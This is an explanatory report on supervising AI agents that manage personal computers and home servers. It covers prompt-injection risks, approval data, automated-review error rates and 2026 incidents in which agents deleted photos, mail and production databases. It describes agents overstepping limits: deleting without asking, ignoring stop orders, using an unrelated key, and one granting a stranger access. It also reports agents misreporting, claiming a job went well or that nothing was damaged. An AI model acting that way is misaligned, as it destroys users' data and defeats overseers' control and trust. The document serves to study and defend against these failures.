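A person is good at noticing a wrong result that is visible before it takes effect. If the checkout page shows two routers when she asked for one, she can refuse the purchase. She may also notice the agent opening a site unrelated to the task. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, an agent that had read a malicious email began deleting the user's mail without asking, and someone watching could have stopped it partway through.

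In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome read parts of the pages that were hidden from human visitors, and every agent read text further down the page than the user had scrolled. An agent can therefore receive an instruction that the user can't catch because it never appears on her screen.

Some leaks also happen before she can stop them, even if she is watching. A web address can contain private information, and opening it sends that information to the site. She would see only a page loading, perhaps with a long address. Chrome allows the model to write only known public addresses, and this restriction works whether or not she is paying attention. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so anything visible there goes to Anthropic before she can object.

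The agent's own report can also mislead the user. In Hossen's test, one agent approved a stranger's access and then reported that it had cleared an obstacle to the job. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the job had gone well. The account's list of connected programs would have shown the new one, but few people check that list after asking for a summary.

### The router page

A stranger who chose the router's DNS address could direct every device in the house to the wrong servers. The owner should put the exact address in her request rather than ask the agent to find one online and enter it. If she wants advice, she can have an agent research the options in a logged-out browser, then choose one herself and start a new session to make the change.

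For that session, she could create a browser profile logged in only to the router and close any tabs she doesn't need. Then the agent can't leak her email or reach her bank account, and it won't read strangers' web pages. She should log in herself so that the password never enters the chat. Some risk remains, since router pages can display the Wi-Fi password and may include text from outside, such as the names of visitors' phones. If the browser warns about the router's certificate, she should check that the address is her router's and then deal with the warning herself.

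Watching the agent works fairly well here because the result is one short number that she already knows. Before the agent saves the setting, she can compare the field with the address she wrote down and make sure that the button saves the change and doesn't reset the router. This check would catch a wrong address whether it came from a mistake or a planted instruction, but it has to happen before the page is saved, so the agent needs to ask for her confirmation first. Setting all this up takes longer than typing the address herself, so the separate profile is worthwhile mainly if she'll reuse it for other jobs.

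## Usage data and automatic approval in deployed agents

An owner only has to check one number when an agent changes the router's address, but someone who uses an agent every day has to supervise thousands of actions, nearly all of them harmless. The companies that make agents have records of how people do this, mostly from coding agents. These run the same kinds of commands as an agent on a home server, though usually on files that are easier to restore.

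### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The rest came from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, for which the company could examine only individual tool calls.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

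Anthropic thinks both changes happen because people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been more willing than most, from the start, to let an agent work on its own.

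Users mostly interrupted for practical reasons. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons, although "doing too much" may include some overreach.

The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, while in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access and in 11% for approval before acting. These stops are useful because they let the user supervise without having to interrupt, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

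The data from customers' agents cover 998,481 tool calls. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Measured human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

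If 0.8% of actions on a home server were also irreversible, an agent that asked only before those actions would prompt its owner about 80 times in 10,000 actions. But the share could be higher there, because nearly half of the calls in the study were for software engineering, where people can usually return to an earlier version. Some home server jobs, such as clearing a full disk, consist mainly of deleting files.

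### Better supervision or less reading

Users may be learning to supervise better, or they may have tired of the prompts and stopped reading them. The rise in interruptions favors the first explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. However, an interruption shows only that the user noticed something about the agent's progress. Interrupting works well in coding, where users can test the result and undo it, but a command that deletes a Docker volume may finish before the user has read it.

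Later data don't settle the matter. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that analyses the work of software teams, used Claude Code records from spring 2026. The median session lasted one minute, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than an hour and a half. In 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time. Each turn runs from one human input to the next, so a long turn can hardly contain much human activity, and the figure is weak evidence of neglect. Some agents were also waiting rather than working, including one that spent over three hours on an automated build and test process. The records don't show whether a user stopped the agent or gave it more information.

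In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Many of the 7% they refused may have been harmless too, if users preferred another approach.

By August the acceptance rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic, while users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. People evidently read the plans. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a user has to reject a plan to change anything in it, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

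Tests that plant a dangerous command give better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

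The testers had no files of their own at risk, and the company published the result while announcing a product that replaces prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked faster from the start. Yan's participants did much better, but judging requests was their main job and they often saw unwanted requests. The testers were busy with other work, as the owner would be.

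These rates would greatly affect when an agent should ask. With the invented numbers used earlier, a prompt before deleting the album volume saves the owner an average of 173 seconds if she refuses 60% of unwanted actions, 49 seconds if she refuses 17%, and 14 seconds if she refuses 5%. Answering the prompt takes her 15 seconds, so late in a long session it may not be worth asking her even when the deletion could lose her forty hours.

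Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Experienced users watch the agent's progress and argue with its plans, but many hardly read individual permission prompts, and many have found ways to avoid them. In Anthropic's figures, 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that allow some shell commands without a prompt. A common kind allows any Python program, which is much broader than it seems because a Python program can also delete files.

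### Four ways to run Claude Code

In 2026 a Claude Code user could approve actions one by one, confine the agent to a sandbox, let a second model review its actions, or turn the checks off. The table shows what would happen under each option if the agent on the home server tried to delete the old phone backups.

| Choice | What decides | What happens to the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The owner, when a prompt appears | The agent waits for her answer |
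| Sandbox | Limits that the operating system enforces | The deletion fails if the agent can't write to that folder, and can go ahead if it can |
| Automated review | A second model | The deletion runs unless the model judges that her request doesn't cover it |
| No checks | Only the agent | The agent deletes them |

The owner can combine these choices, for example by running automated review inside a sandbox and adding standing rules for particular commands. A rule that forbids an action applies even when the checks are off. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still asks in that mode before certain deletions, such as erasing the user's whole home folder, unless the user turns off that prompt as well.

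A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can affect, but it doesn't check whether they are wise. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project folder and turns off network access by default, while a separate setting controls when the agent must stop and ask for approval. The sandbox protects everything outside the folder, but if the owner starts the agent in the folder that holds her photos, the agent can delete them without leaving the sandbox.

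Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring the network or the host machine break the isolation. Updating the album program requires both, because the agent has to download the new version and control Docker. A sandbox is much better suited to clearing old album exports, which requires neither the network nor the host machine.

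Anthropic first released automated review, which it calls auto mode, as a research preview for Team customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, the company made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers, and newer versions then made it the default for terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A homelab owner who installs Claude Code now will therefore usually start in auto mode unless she chooses another setting.

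She might not expect that auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The usage study called such stops an important kind of oversight. According to Anthropic, the agent still asks when the user's request explicitly depends on its asking, so she could write "list the files and wait for my answer before deleting anything". A standing rule that requires her approval is safer, because the harness enforces it.

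The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox an operating-system boundary. Instructions can also weaken supervision. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million shared instruction files and estimated that about one in seventeen tells agents to proceed with less human control.

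### The errors of automated review

Anthropic published two error rates for auto mode when it launched. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, and it let through 9 of 52 real overreaching actions (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the second rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Each of the 52 actions had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

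Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. This is the same rate of 1 in 500 used earlier.

| | Run | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful actions | About 3 | About 17 |
| 9,980 harmless actions | About 9,940 | About 40 |

About 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions run (20 × 0.17), but the uncertainty in the 17% means the number could be anywhere from about 2 to 6. About 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions are stopped (9,980 × 0.004), so roughly seven in ten stops are unnecessary. These stops don't usually interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

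With no checks, all 20 harmful actions would run. If the owner approved each action herself and caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers did, about 17 would run. To match the automated reviewer, she would have to catch 83% while answering thousands of prompts. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions, but only a large error would reverse it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. On the home server, a reviewer might similarly accept "free some space" as permission to delete the phone backups. The owner can reduce this risk by naming the folders the agent may clear.

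OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in the other 3 it stops and asks the user, who would have faced 720 prompts without the reviewer.

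In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This doesn't show it is better than Anthropic's, which was tested on real cases. It also can't stop anything harmful among the 9,280 actions it doesn't review. Trębacz and colleagues say nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security, but they argue that frequent prompts also create risks, because frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad rules.

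Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also gives new users automated review by default. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report what share of harmful actions it catches, so these figures are better evidence of convenience than of safety.

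### Newer versions and an independent test

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands it had planted for the 1,053 testers, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to just 943. This result doesn't mean that the reviewer's miss rate has fallen from 17% to 11%, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while overreach often looks like reasonable work. The first published rates may also no longer hold, because Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the reviewer.

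A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both rates apply only to flagged sessions, and a model did the grading. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

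Researchers at Singapore Management University tested auto mode independently and found a smaller benefit. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 682 coding tasks in which a legitimate request could easily lead to harm, such as deleted data or a leaked password. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. But agents safely completed fewer tasks with auto mode (44.0%) than without it (57.4%).

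In a further test of 102 tasks, the harmful behavior was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks without approval and in 62.7% with auto mode, a difference of only nine tasks. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

These results don't measure the product as most people use it. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on models from other companies, and the runs without approval used different surrounding software. Wu and colleagues were also promoting a rival system, Caper, but they identify a real weakness. A command such as `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that doesn't appear in the command. On the home server, a script called `cleanup.sh` could remove cached downloads or the albums.

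Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace with no network connection, records what changes, and gives that record to the reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues used it in place of auto mode's reviewer, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. But Caper can't undo changes outside the copy, so it wouldn't help if a command had already reached the router. A script could also run harmlessly in the trial and delete files on a later run.

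Whether automated review is an improvement therefore depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for someone who has turned off every check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The company says it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and gives similar advice about sensitive operations in its current documentation.

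That advice depends on a careful reviewer, and few of the testers were careful by their fiftieth prompt. The owner could leave the album exports and cached downloads to automated review and require her own approval for anything that touches the photos or the Docker volumes. She would see only a few prompts and could check what a volume contains before answering.

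## Reported losses on personal computers and accounts

Some people have already lost files or email to an agent they were using. In 2026 several of them posted about it on X, Reddit or GitHub, often with screenshots of the agent's messages. The table compares five of the best-known cases. The last column gives a limit that would probably have prevented the loss even if the agent had made the same mistake.

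| Case (2026) | Task and access | Did the agent ask first? | Lost | Recovered | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Davidov, February | Organise his wife's desktop, with access to her files | Yes, about temporary Office files | 15 years of family photos | Almost 27,000 files | No access to the photo folder |
| Summer Yue, February | Sort her email, with access to her Gmail account | No, although she had told it to | Hundreds of emails deleted or archived | Not reported | A credential that can only read mail |
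| Matt Shumer, July | A clean-up, with full access to his Mac | No prompt reported | Most of his files | Not reported | A sandbox around the project folder |
| Sebastien Guillemot, August | Write a clean-up script, with access to all his files | No prompt reported | 700 GB, including a week's work | Most of it | A test account that can't change his files |
| "Craig", September | Rebuild a test copy of a project, with access to the originals | No prompt reported | 48,218 files and the project's history | None reported | Read-only access to the originals |

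### Approval for one thing, deletion of another

Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted the folder that held 15 years of his wife's photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on what the agent took to be a separate, empty folder.

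Davidov had approved only the removal of the Office files, so reading that prompt more carefully wouldn't have saved the photos. He could reasonably have expected the agent to ask again before deleting anything else, but the reports don't mention a second prompt.

The photos were nearly lost for good. The command bypassed the Trash, and Davidov's wife didn't use Time Machine, Apple's backup program. iCloud didn't help at first because it had already copied the deletions when it synchronised the folders. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about a feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, so it might have been too late if nobody had opened the folder for a month. He recovered almost 27,000 files, according to *AI apologizes for deleting family photos*.

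### Instructions that nothing enforced

Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was more cautious. She first tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well enough that she trusted it, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her mail without asking. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows a command, which the agent had labelled the "nuclear option", to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

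According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thinks the larger inbox made the conversation so long that OpenClaw compressed it and lost her instruction. If so, her trial on a small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because the conversation wouldn't have grown long enough to be compressed. A rule enforced by the harness, or a credential that could only read mail, would still have worked after the compression.

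The developer who lost 48,218 files had also clearly told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent addressed him as Craig, and his full name isn't public. He had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock options, and ten went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case his live files.

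The agent wrote its own script to clear the old test copy. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script had a safeguard for the linked folders but not for the folders nested below them. It followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which should have been deleted. The safeguard suggests that the agent was trying to follow Craig's instruction and failed. If the agent had used an account that could read the originals but not change them, Windows would have blocked their deletion.

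Repeating an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it either. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, told Replit's coding agent eleven times not to change anything. It still wiped a production database and destroyed more than 1,200 records, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*.

### The wrong folder

Shumer and Guillemot each lost a home folder, which holds nearly all of a user's own files, because a command deleted the wrong location. Programs usually find this folder through a variable called HOME. On July 10, Shumer, an AI investor, was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts, got the value of HOME wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the whole folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*.

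OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, who explained that the model typically tries to set the HOME variable to a temporary folder but deletes the real home folder by mistake. He wrote that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without the sandbox or automated review. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have blocked the deletion.

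Guillemot lost his files during a safety test. Agents kept leaving unwanted files in his computer's temporary folder, so he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to clear them. Fable suggested checking for agents that were still running, but he found the resulting code too complicated. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults, and Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to less capable models, ending with Opus 4.8.

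Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would identify the home folder as dangerous to delete. The script passed, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable that held the home folder's location and deleted the folder. Tom's Hardware speculates that Fable might have caught the error. Either way, a test of deletion commands should run where it can't reach anything valuable.

An earlier case is even closer to the home server owner's request to free some space. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* reports that a developer asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache, and it wiped his whole D: drive. None of these reports describes anyone reading the command before it ran.

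### Losses on servers

The best-documented server cases come from businesses, but home servers also have databases, storage volumes and keys with broad permissions. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had run into a login problem during routine work on a test system and found a key in an unrelated file. Someone had created the key to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage.

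Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an AI agent deleted the company's database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with one request to the cloud provider Railway. An access key limited to managing web domains would have prevented the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay before permanent deletion to more cases. Few home servers have a provider that can restore deleted data.

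In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the tables of a production database belonging to the developer Bruno Lemos. The model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook another production database for a test one later that month, and that backups saved only part of the data. An agent can't make this mistake if it has only the test database's password.

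OpenAI knew about this kind of behavior before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its examples, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines by name, and when the model couldn't find them, it deleted others (Сизов, 2026, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*). OpenAI also found that the model tended to assume an action was allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden it. Instructions to be especially persistent made the problem worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

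### Why a stop often comes too late

Craig's agent deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. If he had been watching, he would still have lost about 4,700 files if he took ten seconds to understand what was happening and stop it, and about 14,000 if he took thirty. At PocketOS, the agent sent a single request, and interrupting it afterwards wouldn't necessarily have stopped Railway from carrying that request out. Shumer and Guillemot stopped their agents only after most of the damage was done.

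Yue's agent worked more slowly, but it kept going after she told it to stop. She sent the orders from her phone, then had to run to the Mac mini running the agent and kill its processes. The model may not act on a chat message, which is just more text in its input, but killing the process ends the program whatever the model does.

An attempt to stop an agent can also appear to work when it hasn't. In October 2026 a Windows user reported that Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of files over about 50 minutes, which should have been enough time to intervene. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), a sub-agent trying to clear temporary files had targeted the user's own files by mistake. When the user tried to stop it, a message said the task had stopped, but the deletion continued. Perhaps the software had ended the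 sub-agent without ending the command it had already started.

Claude Code then checked that folders such as Documents and Downloads still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, but the folders were empty. Most of the files were permanently lost, apart from some projects that the user had also stored on GitHub. After an accident like this, an owner should open a few files herself before accepting the agent's assurance.

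Often nobody is watching the agent. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to a November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

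The owner of a home server needs a way to stop the agent without relying on the model, such as killing its processes or unplugging the server. Once a deletion has begun, this can only limit the damage. Giving the agent an account that can't delete her photos would protect them even while she is out.

### Were the users at fault?

Many commenters blamed the users. TechRadar reported a consensus on Reddit that Craig's loss was "a major skill issue" because he hadn't kept a remote copy of the project. In the Slashdot comments on *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), one reader wrote that anyone who gives an agent full access is responsible for what follows. Others replied that makers give agents too much access by default, and that a product for ordinary people has to be safe to use without expert knowledge.

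Why the agent deleted the files is a separate question from why the owner couldn't recover them. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, which let the agent work directly on his computer, and that choice contributed to the deletion. Even so, Sottiaux wrote that the system shouldn't behave this way even without its safeguards, and promised additional protection. Warnings also have limited effect. Lemos had blamed Shumer's settings only hours before losing his own database, according to *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026).

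The criticism is weaker for Davidov and Yue. Davidov never approved the deletion of the photos, and Yue had run a trial and told the agent to ask first. Both gave an agent the ability to delete things they couldn't spare, but the products allowed this in ordinary use. Davidov's family should have had a backup, but most people who want help with a messy desktop don't know how developers protect their files. The photos also belonged to Davidov's wife, who hadn't given the agent the job.

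Craig gave a clear instruction, and the agent wrote the faulty script. Craig admitted that he was responsible for the missing remote copy. He had a Git repository, which records earlier versions of files, but the script destroyed its stored contents too. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) explains that a repository on the same computer isn't an independent backup. Guillemot had no daily backup either, which is hard to defend when testing deletion commands. But he was trying to make deletion safer, and the agent wrote the test that contained the error.

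At PocketOS, Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. His company was also at fault, because it had left a key where the agent could find it. Railway had given that key far more power than its purpose required and stored the backups with the data they were meant to protect.

Zac Cook turned off Claude Code's checks so that it could work for hours without him. In October 2026 the agent deleted the contents of his C: drive, probably because of a badly written command, but he restored about 98% of the data from his daily backups, according to Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»*. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that auto mode would very probably have prevented the deletion. That is plausible for an obviously destructive command, but auto mode might have missed the danger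 in a script like the one Craig's agent ran.

Better backup habits would have saved most of the lost files, so critics can reasonably blame users for those losses. They have a weaker case for blaming users for the deletions themselves, since only Shumer and Cook are known to have switched off protections that might have stopped the agent.

### What these reports can't show

Nobody can calculate from news stories how often agents destroy files. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 deletions extremely rare, but the coverage doesn't give the total number of sessions. One Slashdot reader objected that many victims never post about their losses, and that employers may forbid it. But dramatic stories spread easily. Millions of people saw Shumer's post, while the many clean-ups that went well attracted no attention. Most of these cases involve Claude or Codex, which may only reflect how many people use them.

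The accounts often rely on the user's memory and the agent's own explanation. Yue's agent wrote "I violated it" about her instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a statement is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce an apology without access to what went wrong. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes the same objection to the agent's "confession" at PocketOS. Command logs would be better evidence, but few victims publish them in full.

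People sometimes disagree about whether an agent caused a loss. In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost a finished season weeks before its release, and the backup system failed as well. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent on the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

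The reports also can't show whether people would lose less if they did the same work themselves. People sometimes delete the wrong folder too, but technology sites are unlikely to report it. A fair comparison would give people and agents similar clean-up tasks and the same access, then count the files each group lost.

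## How home-server owners limit and supervise agents

A few home-server owners have published accounts of what they let their agents do. Their arrangements range from an agent that only suggests commands to seven agents that run on a schedule and act on their own. These owners chose to write about their experience, and some are describing tools they built. Someone whose agent ruined a server may be less inclined to write a tutorial. The accounts are useful for seeing what is possible and how it can fail, but not for judging which arrangement is safest.

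Several of these owners use Proxmox, which lets one physical computer run many virtual machines and containers. Proxmox includes a hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. The album program might run in one virtual machine and the household's DNS service in another, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the other.

### The agent proposes and the person types

*Using OpenCode as a SysAdmin* is a first-person account of starting with a looser arrangement and then tightening it. The writer gave OpenCode, a command-line agent, access to a home server through SSH, the usual way of running commands on another computer. Within minutes the agent had inspected the disks, network and services and documented the setup. It then used those notes to plan a move to Proxmox. The plan called for proper exports of the running databases, not just copies of their files, and the writer later restored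 every service without corrupted data.

The agent also did things nobody had asked for. While checking whether a disk was healthy, it tried to get administrator rights to mount it, and the writer had to stop it. Later it committed changes to the project's history without asking, and the writer interrupted before the agent could send them to a remote copy. Neither action did any harm, but the writer stopped letting the agent run commands. From then on the agent proposed each command, and the writer read it, ran it and pasted the output back.

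The writer found this surprisingly comfortable, but it is slow. It protects the server only if the owner understands the commands, since a tired owner can paste a harmful command as easily as she can click "allow". The main advantage is that nothing happens while she is away.

In *AI Agent Instructions and Restrictions*, Krejczinger (2025) reserves only the most powerful commands for the user. Agents must never use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and must instead write a script for the user to run.

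### A fixed list of commands

In *I still don't want to give Claude SSH access*, SangheeSon describes HomeButler, a tool that gives an agent a short list of commands instead of a shell. SangheeSon built it because agents had become capable enough that giving one a shell felt reckless. With a shell, an agent can delete or restart anything, and it may run the right command on the wrong machine. With HomeButler, the agent can run `doctor`, which reports problems such as a disk that is 91% full, a stopped container or a backup more than a week old. The agent explains the report in plain language and leaves the repair to the owner.

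The `doctor` command doesn't need a model, so cron can run it every night and the owner can ask an agent only when something looks wrong. But an agent limited to the tool's commands can investigate only what the tool's author foresaw. If an unusual log file fills the disk and no command lists large files, the agent can't find it.

SangheeSon reports no accidents and no figures for time saved. A commenter pointed out that restarting a service, which counts as safe, can set off other failures. For example, restarting a database can bring down the album program that depends on it, and restarting the DNS service can briefly cut off the whole household.

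A Proxmox forum member who runs servers for family and friends described a longer list in *[Community project] Proximo*, a thread about a tool for managing Proxmox with an agent. Actions that have proved safe run unattended, and everything else waits for a person. The model can't write its own commands. He wanted the system to keep working after his death, for relatives who report problems by complaining about the wifi. Other members suspected that AI had written the post, so the post is better treated as a design idea than as evidence that the design works.

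### Free reading, with approval for each change

Most questions about a server can be answered without changing anything on it. *Giving an LLM the keys to my Proxmox cluster (carefully)* describes how the owner of four Proxmox machines built a workflow for recurring questions, such as whether the machines were in contact with each other and why a container was unreachable. The model can look up answers freely, because the worst result of reading is a wrong answer, but the workflow pauses for a person's approval before the model changes anything. The agent is meant to have its own account with narrow permissions, and the workflow is meant to log every tool call. The article presents design rules and doesn't report how well they worked.

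Letting an agent only read also carries risks. Logs and configuration files often contain passwords, and an agent that uses a hosted model sends whatever it reads to the provider. On many home servers, an owner who gives an account Docker access just to read container logs also gives it the equivalent of root, because the account can start a new container with the server's whole disk attached and change its files.

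*Why I Use an AI Agent to Manage My Server* argues for more convenience. Its author lets an agent read and search freely but requires approval for deletions, restarts and configuration changes. The author argues that a script checks for one cause, while an agent can work through several, such as a port conflict, a damaged volume or a configuration file error. The author estimates that five requests a day to check the logs take 15 minutes of switching between tasks, and says the agent can handle this in one exchange. Each agent action takes 3 to 10 seconds, so typing a familiar command is still faster.

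The article also says restarts need approval, but in its sample session the agent finds a port conflict, restarts the container and reports back, with no mention of an approval prompt. The author may have left the prompt out. Any owner with such a rule should test it by asking the agent to restart something unimportant and checking whether it has to wait for approval.

Proximo, the tool from the forum thread, aims to make the approval better informed by working out a change's effects first. In *I didn't trust an AI with my Proxmox cluster*, Broadway explains that he had pictured an agent deleting a storage pool and only then learning which virtual machines had lost their disks. In his example, a request to delete a storage pool produces a plan naming two virtual machines that would no longer start and a container that would lose a data volume. Proximo also takes a snapshot before risky changes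 if the storage allows it, and records each plan and confirmation in a log that reveals later tampering.

A list of affected machines is much easier to judge than a bare command, and Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that such information helps people refuse harmful requests. But the tool, which Broadway wrote with Claude, was days old and had no users when he described it, and most of its tests ran against a simulated Proxmox. He warns that its risk ratings are only advisory and a "low" rating doesn't mean an action is safe.

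### A general shell, with the agent acting alone

In *I Ran 7 Autonomous AI Agents on My Homelab Proxmox Cluster*, Vik describes giving agents much more freedom. Vik has three Proxmox machines and 13 containers. Every three hours, one agent logs in to all three machines, checks their services and files a report if something is down. Others run once or twice a day on tasks such as sorting email, auditing code projects and ranking job advertisements. Each agent follows a plain-text checklist.

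On its first run, the server agent reported that a remote-access container had stopped while everything else was running. Vik hadn't told it to look for that container. The daily summary of job ads replaced a task Vik had been doing by hand twice a week.

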